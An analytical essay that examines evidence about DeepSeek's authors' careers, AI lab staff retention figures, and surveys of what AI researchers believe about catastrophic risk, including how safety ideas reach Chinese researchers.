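### The Hoover and Stanford study of DeepSeek

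*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) is the most detailed work on DeepSeek and covers the 223 people who co-wrote at least one of five papers that the company released between January 2024 and February 2025. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published the study with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

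Zegart and Johnston looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that lists each author's papers, their citations and the institutions printed beside their name. A program then sorted each person's institutions by year to produce a career path, such as China to the United States and back. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added authors from DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers.

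| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At least one American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people with an American affiliation in 2025, 31 had it for a single year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more.

The share with purely Chinese careers looks steady at a little over half, but the 2026 figures leave out 85 authors with no known affiliation, up from 22 a year earlier. The true share would be 65% if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. It is probably closer to 65%, because people without a record tend to be beginners. In 2025, the ten authors whose records listed no institution had published about four papers each. New graduates, whom DeepSeek has said it prefers, are therefore the most likely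 to be missing.

The affiliations on papers also don't always show where an author studied. Someone who earned a master's degree in California but published nothing there would look as though they had never left China.

Zegart and Johnston found that most DeepSeek authors with American experience had returned to China. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) used this finding to argue that the United States must do more to keep foreign researchers. But a sample of DeepSeek authors leaves out nearly every Chinese researcher who moved to America and stayed, so it can't show what share return. Measuring that share would require data on everyone who moved.

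### Doubtful matches

Liang Wenfeng's career path is the clearest sign of an error in Zegart and Johnston's data. They list him among six researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but according to 36Kr's interview with him, his background is entirely local. The interview could have left something out, but it would be strange for it to omit several stints at American institutions by the founder of China's most famous AI lab.

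Some of the 65 American institutions in the study are also odd places to find in the careers of DeepSeek authors. At least ten are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center and Pfizer. The list also includes Creative Commons, which writes the copyright licences printed on many papers, and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. It seems more likely that a program recorded an identity number as an employer than that a DeepSeek author once worked for ORCID.

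A few of the medical matches may be right, since DeepSeek hires from outside computing and its author lists include people who labelled data. The match for the author listed only as B. Zhang seems less likely, because that person had ties to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022, a long career for someone at a lab that mostly recruited recent graduates.

Current affiliations give a rough check on how common such errors are. Everyone in the 2025 sample had signed a DeepSeek paper within about a year, so nearly all of them should have had a current Chinese affiliation. The records placed 30 of the 201 elsewhere, including 15 in the United States and one in Panama. Peiyi Wang, who signed all five papers, is listed at Boston College. Some of the 30 could be interns who left to do a doctorate abroad, but many of the others are probably cases of mistaken identity.

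### How two people become one record

These mistakes happen because the name on a paper doesn't prove who the author is. For each new paper, OpenAlex has to infer which existing author record it belongs to or create a new one. This is harder with Chinese names because papers in English print them in pinyin, the standard spelling in Roman letters, usually without the characters or tones that would distinguish many of them. For example, 王 and 汪 are different surnames, but both become Wang.

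If OpenAlex merges two researchers with the same name into one record, the data can show moves that never happened. Suppose one Wenfeng Liang stays in Hangzhou and publishes papers in 2016, 2019 and 2022, while another stays in Texas and publishes in 2017 and 2020. Sorting all five papers by year would make them look like the work of one researcher who moved from China to the United States, back to China, to the United States again and back to China. Zegart and Johnston give this same sequence as an example of how researchers "circulate" between the two countries, and their description of their method mentions no check for namesakes.

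In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested OpenAlex on 900 Chinese scholars whose publications they had worked out separately. Of these scholars, 87 had more than one author record and 72 had none. Zhao and Chen judged precision, the share of papers in a record that belong to the person, to be fairly low for Chinese, American and European scholars alike. The record for one "Zhiguo Zhang" contained three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three people.

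OpenAlex also gave the wrong publication year for 162 of the 463 papers that Zhao and Chen checked in detail. Wrong years are a serious problem for a study that orders jobs by date and counts people's years abroad. But the error rates for DeepSeek's authors may differ, because Zhao and Chen sampled authors in leading journals, while AI researchers often publish at conferences.

Harzing (2026), in *The myth of the academic superstar*, found a far worse case in a ranking based on the Web of Science, where "Y Wang" publishes 40 articles a day. That ranking can lump together everyone with the same surname and initial, whereas OpenAlex tries to separate them. But OpenAlex's staff admitted in their *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that they had not finished their planned improvements, because telling authors apart "is hard".

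False matches would lower the count of researchers who have never left China, because one paper by a foreign namesake in a researcher's record would make them look as though they had been abroad. If this had happened to a fifth of such researchers, the real number in the 2025 study would be about 139 out of 201 (69%), rather than 111. The namesake's citations also go into the record, so researchers with American ties would appear to be the most cited group, as Zegart and Johnston found, even if time in America had no effect on anyone's work. Split records have the opposite effect, because someone whose American papers are in a second record will look as though they never left China.

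The update gives another reason for doubt. In 2025, 31 people had signed all five papers, and in 2026, 31 had signed all seven. Anyone who signed all seven must have signed the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had only Chinese ones, but in 2026 only ten of the 31 did. If both counts are right, at least four of DeepSeek's most regular authors gained a foreign affiliation in about a year. It is more likely that OpenAlex changed how it sorted their papers.

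So the study suggests that a large share of DeepSeek's authors, probably more than half, built their careers in China. It doesn't establish whether Liang was right that the V2 team included no returnees, because nobody has checked which of the American affiliations are real.

### Was the team inexperienced?

Zegart and Johnston also disputed the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with untested young researchers. They called its staff "not so green after all", partly because of a comparison with the 265 authors listed on the safety report OpenAI released with its o1 model. One of their measures was the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

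| Group | People | Median papers | Median citations | Median h-index | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 211 | 24 | 249 | 7 | 1,059 |
| Authors of all five DeepSeek papers | 31 | 51 | 501 | 10 | 1,554 |
| All authors of OpenAI's o1 report | 265 | 16 | 338 | 6 | 4,403 |

DeepSeek looks much stronger than OpenAI only if one compares its 31 most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list. Those 31 joined early, and nearly all worked in research and engineering. A fair comparison would use an equally select group from OpenAI, such as people credited on several of its main papers.

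When the full author lists are compared, the typical OpenAI author has more citations, while the typical DeepSeek author has more papers and a slightly higher h-index. This comparison may understate the record of DeepSeek's researchers, because its V3 paper also credited 30 people for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance work. The two groups are roughly level on these figures, which counts against the view that DeepSeek's staff were novices.

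But citations measure fame better than experience. A 27-year-old whose doctoral work became fashionable can easily have more citations than a 50-year-old engineer who never published. Liang preferred recent graduates, but the study doesn't report when anyone graduated.

A lab's success also raises its authors' citations. The median citation count for DeepSeek's full author list had risen from 249 to 681 by the 2026 update, and the Hoover Institution partly attributes the rise to other researchers citing the company's 2025 work.

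### Who kept signing DeepSeek's papers

The Chinese technology outlet Jiazi Guangnian compared author lists and found that 75 of the 86 people (87%) listed on DeepSeek's first model paper, from January 2024, were also listed on the V4 paper 27 months later, in April 2026. Shared names are a much smaller problem here, because two people with the same name rarely work for the same small company.

However, a lab can credit someone on a paper after they have left. Luo Fuli and Guo Daya are both among the 31 people who signed every paper, but Luo now runs Xiaomi's model team and ByteDance has hired Guo. If either had left before the V4 paper came out, counting signatures would miss the departure.

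The count may also miss employees who stayed but moved to a different project, since they might not sign a later paper. It leaves out anyone who did not sign the first paper, including the 53 business, compliance, design and data-labelling staff whom DeepSeek named separately at the time and everyone hired later.

### Retention at the American labs

The best-known retention figures for American labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks job histories. Among people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, the share still there at the end of their second year was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

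SignalFire left out DeepSeek and xAI because they were too new. All 11 of xAI's co-founders have left, but that is weak evidence of how long ordinary engineers stay.

News reports have sometimes misstated the definition. Fortune (2025) wrote that the 80% applied to people hired over the last two years, many of whom could not yet have completed two years in the job. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023. If applicants are right that Anthropic began asking its question about worthless stock in 2025, the question can't explain why this group stayed.

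The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. SignalFire doesn't say how many people each percentage is based on, but if there were 300 at each lab, chance alone would often produce a gap of three points.

The retention gap between Anthropic and Meta is large, but Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI lab separately. Meta also laid off thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023, so many of those who left didn't choose to go. Retention also depends on the mix of jobs. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers leave in a year, compared with about 13% of sales staff and designers. Over two years, those rates would give retention of 83% for engineers and 76% for the others, so a company with a large sales force will tend to have lower retention than a research lab.

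All these figures rely on people updating their own profiles. SignalFire's 2026 report pools data on six AI labs and gives no new retention rate for any of them.

### Newer figures on hiring and leaving

Newer data instead compare hires with departures. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

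These ratios mix up hiring and leaving. If two labs with 100 staff each lose ten people in a year, and one hires 20 while the other hires 160, their ratios will be 2 and 16, although people left both at the same rate. One can partly separate the two effects if the lab's growth is known, because

departures per 100 staff = net growth per 100 staff / (hires per departure − 1).

Zeki puts annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. By this formula, Anthropic would lose about seven people a year for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. These estimates are crude because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. Anthropic still retains staff better, but the gap is about threefold, compared with nearly fourfold in the raw ratios.

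Meta's ranking depends on the measure used. It came last of the four in SignalFire's retention figures in May 2025. Three months later, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that SignalFire had ranked Meta ahead of the other big technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left. Semafor added that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both companies were so small and young.

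A lab can also keep most of its staff and still consist largely of newcomers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months. Growth alone could explain this, since a workforce that grows by 152% a year doubles every nine months. Half its members would have joined in that time even if nobody had left.

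The same growth makes SignalFire's 80% figure a poor description of Anthropic today. If the growth was steady, people who joined before early 2023 could make up only about 4% of its researchers and engineers by August 2026.

### Why the numbers don't belong in one ranking

DeepSeek's 87% would top SignalFire's list, but the two numbers describe different people and different events.

| Source | People counted | What it measures | Result |
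|---|---|---|---|
| Jiazi Guangnian | 86 authors of DeepSeek's first model paper | Signing the V4 paper 27 months later | 87% |
| SignalFire | Employees hired at least two years earlier | Still employed after two years | 64 to 80%, depending on the company |
| Zeki, reported by Nolan | Researchers and engineers | Hires per departure | 2 to 22, depending on the company and period |
| Kedrosky, reported by EconoTimes | All Anthropic employees | Time since joining | Median of about nine months |

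SignalFire measures retention from the day someone is hired, while Jiazi Guangnian measures it from when they appear as an author on a paper, by which time people who disliked the job may already have left. For example, if a lab hires 100 researchers, loses 20 in the first year and then loses five in each of the next two years, its two-year retention measured from job profiles is 75%. If the 80 researchers who remain after the first year all sign a paper, and the 70 who remain two years later sign another, retention calculated from the author lists would be 88%.

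Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic properly would require the same kind of record for both. A researcher could take everyone listed as an author on an early Anthropic paper and find out where each person works now. Zeki did something like this for the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and found that 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left the company.

### Routes into a lab and reasons for taking them

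Career data are most useful for tracing where a lab's people come from. Among DeepSeek's authors, 53 have links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. Even allowing for some false matches, these figures fit accounts that the lab recruits heavily from elite Chinese institutions.

Senior recruits to the American labs often seem to come from the same pool. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic, which brands itself on safety, and Meta, which is famous for its pay offers, were therefore hiring from DeepMind at almost the same rate. Any difference in these recruits' views would have to come from who chose each lab, how the lab picked them, or what happened after they arrived.

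Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and low morale. Some also missed the freedom to do open-ended science. None of these reasons concerns the dangers of AI, although Anthropic was the most common destination.

Individual moves are just as hard to interpret. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Ross Nordeen, one of the co-founders who left xAI, has joined Anthropic. His career record would show a move from the most clearly speed-first lab to the best-known safety-branded one, but not the reason for it. He may have become more worried about AI, been worried all along, or just liked the job.

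Staying at a lab is no clearer a sign of belief, as Dario Amodei's reported doubts about newer employees suggest. An employee waiting for shares to vest looks the same in retention data as one who thinks Anthropic is humanity's best hope.

A lab's overall retention rate gives little information about the views of the staff who stay. At one hypothetical lab, half the staff worry about AI, and after two years 90% of the worried staff and 70% of the others remain. At another, only a tenth worry, and 80% of each group remain after two years. Both labs keep 80% of their staff, but worried people make up 56% of those who stay at the first lab and 10% at the second.

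Even when researchers publicly explain a move, their views of risk may remain unclear. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, said she was leaving because the role had affected her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Researchers might take that job because they fear the process and want to make it safer, or because they welcome it and want to speed it up.

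## Surveys of what AI researchers and lab staff believe about risk

Pollsters have asked researchers about AI risk several times, but they have usually found respondents through conferences, universities or public events. Their results therefore describe the profession better than they describe any one employer.

### Conference authors, by where they studied

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third round. In October 2023 the researchers emailed people who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 for about 16 minutes' work. They got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached.

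For one question, 1,321 people estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Participants who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. This is the opposite of what one would expect if studying in Asia made researchers less worried about AI.

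But the gap is unreliable. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle change their minds. A change of wording had just as large an effect. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants about a disaster caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. This median and the first can't both be right, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster.

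"Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the grouping doesn't show where people went after their education. A Tsinghua graduate counts as Asian-educated whether they work for Google in California or never left Beijing.

In another question, participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. The table shows each group's median probability for each outcome.

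| Outcome for humanity | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America | Educated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Here the Asian-educated researchers look slightly more hopeful than the rest and no more worried about the worst case. A writer could make them seem more or less afraid of AI than other researchers by choosing which survey question to cite.

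The survey is even less useful for learning what staff at particular employers believe. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median extinction probability of 5%, but the "industry" category groups OpenAI with a bank that has a small machine learning team. Lab engineers who don't publish were not invited. Among those invited, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person, which implies a response rate of about 9%, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

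These answers are also three years old, and AI has since advanced much faster than most participants expected. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When Grace and colleagues asked participants in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose a rate slower than the speed at the time and 38% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

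### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

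If hearing the arguments for AI risk makes people worry, a lab's staff could be unworried because few of them have heard those arguments. But people who are already worried may also read more about safety. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own data, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

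Another comparison in their preprint shows a much larger difference, probably because two figures were swapped. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But it also gives the first group's median for that outcome as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. For an extremely good outcome, it reports that 41% of the first group answered above 10%, with a median of 15%, which is also impossible. If the 41% and 71% were swapped, people who had thought more were only slightly more likely to give either extreme more than a 10% chance.

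### What polls in China cover

The available Chinese polls reached students and the general public rather than lab researchers. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports 1,028 responses, split almost evenly between Peking University and Tsinghua. DeepSeek recruits from both universities, so these students resemble its applicants more closely than most samples do. Of the respondents, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed.

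The 80% could include students who were worried about AI, since a student could agree that it will probably help society and also think it has a one in ten chance of destroying it. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The students were surveyed about a year after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They were less keen on a pause than American adults, 51% of whom would have supported one, according to an estimate by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The Jamestown Foundation, which published the student survey, also cites a separate poll of Chinese respondents by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, in which 27.4% supported a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. In answer to another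 question, 90.8% favoured a compulsory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for large models used in social services. Respondents could support a framework without giving anything up, and it is unclear what dangers they wanted it to prevent.

### *Anquan* and guarded answers

Survey answers in English and Chinese are hard to compare, partly because of translation. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It appears in the terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. An English speaker who wants more AI safety research may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, while someone who agrees with the same sentence in Chinese may be thinking of hackers, leaked data or forbidden content. The same percentage of researchers in each country could therefore agree while worrying about different risks.

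The English term "AI safety" is loose too. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined it broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. In that survey, 68% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey, but according to the paper, different definitions may explain the rise. However, when Grace and colleagues added research on biased AI to their examples of AI safety research for some participants, the answers did not differ significantly.

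A pollster can avoid much of the problem by describing an event, because "AI causes human extinction" is harder to misread than *anquan*. A second translator can then translate the Chinese questionnaire back into English without seeing the original, which exposes changes in meaning.

It is harder to tell whether people answer honestly. A researcher in China may not want to seem critical of national AI policy, especially if their employer has state-owned investors. Respondents might hide a worry to sound supportive of the industry, or exaggerate one to echo official calls for safe AI, so the results could be biased in either direction.

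American staff also have reasons to be careful, such as valuable shares and confidentiality agreements. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputation. People who won't speak up in a meeting may also distrust a questionnaire from their employer.

Pollsters can protect people who answer a sensitive question by having each respondent toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of the group say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of people really mean yes, but nobody can tell which ones. This method makes the estimate less precise, and with 300 respondents it could easily be off by ten points.

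### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic has published the best-known survey of a lab's own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with the American public. It sampled 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), dates the survey to August and notes that most questions were the same for both groups. The last two rows of the table come from that summary.

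| Belief or experience | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among people with jobs |
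| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Anthropic's respondents come close to a consensus on the Nobel question. Two of them picked at random would disagree about 16% of the time, compared with 48% for two members of the public.

But they agree about what AI will be able to do, which is different from how much harm it will cause. Two employees in the 91% may both expect a Nobel-level discovery, but one looks forward to cures for cancer while the other fears that such a capable system could design a new virus. Belief in rapid progress probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, but it doesn't determine how likely someone thinks one is.

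Unemployment is the topic in the findings that comes closest to harm. Among both Anthropic's staff and other Americans, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose their jobs. Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in each group. Anthropic's staff seem to reason about job loss much as other Americans do, but to start from a higher estimate of what AI can do.

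That higher estimate may not be a result of hiring. Anthropic's employees use its models constantly, and the survey attributes the difference between the two groups to their experience of AI rather than their theory of the labour market. An employee who arrived as a sceptic could have joined the 91% after a few months of watching an AI agent do the work.

The result also depends on who answered. If half of Anthropic's staff took part, the share of all staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery could be from about 46%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 96%, if every one agreed. If 80% took part, the range would be 73% to 93%. Even the lowest figure is above the public's 39%, so the gap between staff and the public is probably real, but the near-consensus among staff is less certain.

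*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example of self-selection. An audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the event, and their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the figure for AI researchers. Their median fell in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. Slight differences in wording and answer format, and advances in AI between the two surveys, may explain some of the gap, but people who spend an evening on existential risk are also unusually likely to worry about it. Anthropic's respondents selected themselves less strongly, though employees who find such questions tiresome may have skipped them.

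Anthropic has also used staff opinion to help decide how risky a model is. According to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR noted that one of the 16 had never directly answered the key question. Each answer counts for about six percentage points. This survey was also about capability, but it shows why shared beliefs inside a lab matter. If all 16 underestimated the model for the same reason, asking more of their colleagues might not have revealed the mistake.

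### No comparable survey of other labs

There seems to be no published survey of how dangerous staff at xAI, Meta, DeepSeek or any other Chinese lab think AI is. This weakens every claim about internal consensus. No data for either lab supports the claim that xAI's engineers worry less than Anthropic's, since Anthropic's 91% figure is about something else. The claim that DeepSeek's researchers all think alike also lacks support, because there is no figure for how much their views vary.

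The closest study to a comparison across labs is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and others at universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The main division was between lab researchers and academics, and the academics were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth.

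If people at rival labs have views closer to one another's than to those of academics, working at a frontier lab may shape opinion more than a particular lab's interview questions do. People who expect explosive growth may also be more eager to join a lab.

However, Field and colleagues can't show how the labs differ from each other, because the 25 people in their study came from at least seven institutions, an average of fewer than four each. If a lab's staff were evenly divided on a question, four employees picked at random would still all give the same answer one time in eight.

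### Why a country's average can't stand in for a lab

There are no figures for individual labs, and a lab's figure could be very different from the national one. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 2,000 are worried about catastrophe, and one lab employs 300 of the 10,000. The national figure is 20%, but anywhere from none to all of the lab's staff could be worried. If all 300 began unworried and then changed their minds, the national figure would rise only to 23%.

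The American average on the Nobel question was 39%, while the figure for Anthropic's employees was 91%. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, which its researcher Eileen Yam discussed with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, also found a "night and day" gap between a wary American public and optimistic AI experts. A Chinese average is a similarly poor guide to the views of lab staff, particularly at a lab like DeepSeek, which hires a few hundred people from a very large country and rejects many applicants.

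### A survey that could settle most of the question

A better survey would put the same questions to staff at several labs in the week they join and again one and two years later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) shows that repeated polling is practical, at least with outside experts. It began in June 2025 and had completed three rounds by November.

The survey would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, and ideally also poll applicants before the lab chose between them. The invented figures below show why. In each case, 40% of staff who have been at a lab for two years are worried about AI, but the cause of that percentage is different.

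| What happened | Applicants worried | New recruits worried | Remaining recruits worried after two years | Did individuals change their answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab favoured worried applicants | 20% | 40% | 40% | No |
| The lab attracted worried applicants | 40% | 40% | 40% | No |
| Recruits became worried at work | 20% | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Unworried recruits left | 20% | 20% | 40% | No |

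A single poll of current staff would show only that 40% are worried. Polling recruits twice without tracking individuals would still not distinguish the last two cases. In the fourth case, a lab that hired 80 unworried people and 20 worried ones could reach 40% without anyone changing their mind, if 50 of the unworried recruits left and all the worried ones stayed.

Pollsters should record where each person earned each degree and where they have worked since, not just their nationality. They could then compare people trained in China who work at DeepSeek with people trained in China who work at Meta. If the two groups' views on risk were closer to each other's than to those of their own colleagues, training would look more important than the employer. Pollsters should also record type of job and age, since DeepSeek's recruits have tended to be young.

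The questions should cover the chance of extinction, what the lab ought to do about the danger, and whether the respondent would tell a manager that a release was unsafe. Using the AI Impacts wording for the extinction question would allow researchers to compare the answers with those of thousands of conference authors.

An outside organisation would have to run the survey and keep respondents' names from their employers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which is about how employees use AI, asks for their name, team and start date. That is reasonable for a study of productivity, but an employee who thinks the company is reckless might not want to say so under their own name.

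Labs have good reason to refuse, because a headline about how many engineers expect a disaster could alarm investors and regulators. A simpler version would be to survey current staff once and group their answers by start date. Even if Anthropic's newer recruits were more worried, the question about worthless stock might not be the reason, because earlier recruits have had longer to change their minds and some have left.

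## How safety ideas reach Chinese researchers trained at home and abroad

When Liang Wenfeng said that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model included no returnees, he was talking about talent. But if Chinese researchers mostly learn to fear an AI catastrophe in the West, a lab with few returnees will also have few people who fear one, even if it never asks anybody about risk. This exposure hypothesis depends on four claims:

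1. Worry about catastrophic AI risk spread first through English-language universities, internet forums and labs.
2. Chinese researchers who went abroad met it there.
3. Researchers who stayed in China did not.
4. Labs that avoid returnees therefore employ fewer people who share the worry.

### Where the worry came from

The idea that advanced AI could threaten humanity came mostly from the West. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the argument famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese researchers attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain and signed a statement on extinction risk released by a San Francisco organisation.

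However, the ideas reached China years before DeepSeek existed. Bostrom's book came out in Chinese in 2015, and *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, followed in 2020. Russell also co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which Tsinghua University Press published in Chinese in 2013. The textbook lists the end of the human race as a possible result of success in AI. That argument comes in the last chapters, which many students never read, so the translation shows only that it was available in Chinese.

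### What a year in America would add

Among DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation, the most common stay was one year. Whether someone would encounter safety ideas in that time depends on where and when they went. A visitor to Russell's research group in 2024 would have often heard about loss of control, but someone who spent 2014 working on medical images might never have heard of it. Even most of the AI experts in the survey described earlier had never heard of instrumental convergence.

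Suppose a researcher has a chance *q* of meeting the arguments in any one year. After *n* years, the chance of having met them at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose a student's chance of meeting the arguments in a given year, *q*, is 20% in America and 10% in China. Over four years of study, a student who stays in China has a 34% chance of meeting them. Spending one of those years in America raises the chance to 42%, and spending all four there raises it to 59%. So a full American doctorate could make a large difference, but the typical stay in the DeepSeek data would make a small one.

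The figure for *q* has also changed over time, probably a lot. Many more people everywhere have discussed AI risk since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Much of China's elite AI talent developed after that, mainly in domestic companies, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). A DeepSeek recruit who graduated in Beijing in 2025 may therefore have heard more about extinction than someone who returned from Stanford in 2012.

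### Channels inside China

The weakest of the four claims is that researchers who stayed in China did not encounter concerns about AI risk, because those concerns now reach China through several channels.

University research is probably the most important route by which safety ideas reach future lab staff. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, has tracked Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put the average at nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, with 11 research groups responsible for a substantial portion. The monthly figure was about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Some of this growth may reflect the growth of AI research as a whole. But most of the groups are at universities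 and have students who will look for jobs.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior scientists together to write joint statements. Two of the four founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University. The others are Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings since October 2023, including one each in Beijing and Shanghai. The latest statement is mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, but it also warns of losing control over autonomous systems.

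Only invited experts attend these meetings, so they reach very few people directly. They could reach many more indirectly, since Yao is dean of two Tsinghua institutes. In March 2026 the chief executive of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, led a delegation to one of them, the College of AI, for a joint safety seminar. A compulsory course would be better evidence that ordinary Tsinghua students hear the arguments, because a seminar reaches only those who attend.

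Yao and Zhang also complicate the hypothesis. Both studied and worked in America, which fits the idea that returnees brought concern about AI risk home. But their students in Beijing can then encounter it without leaving China. The more effectively returnees spread this concern, the less their views will differ from those of other researchers.

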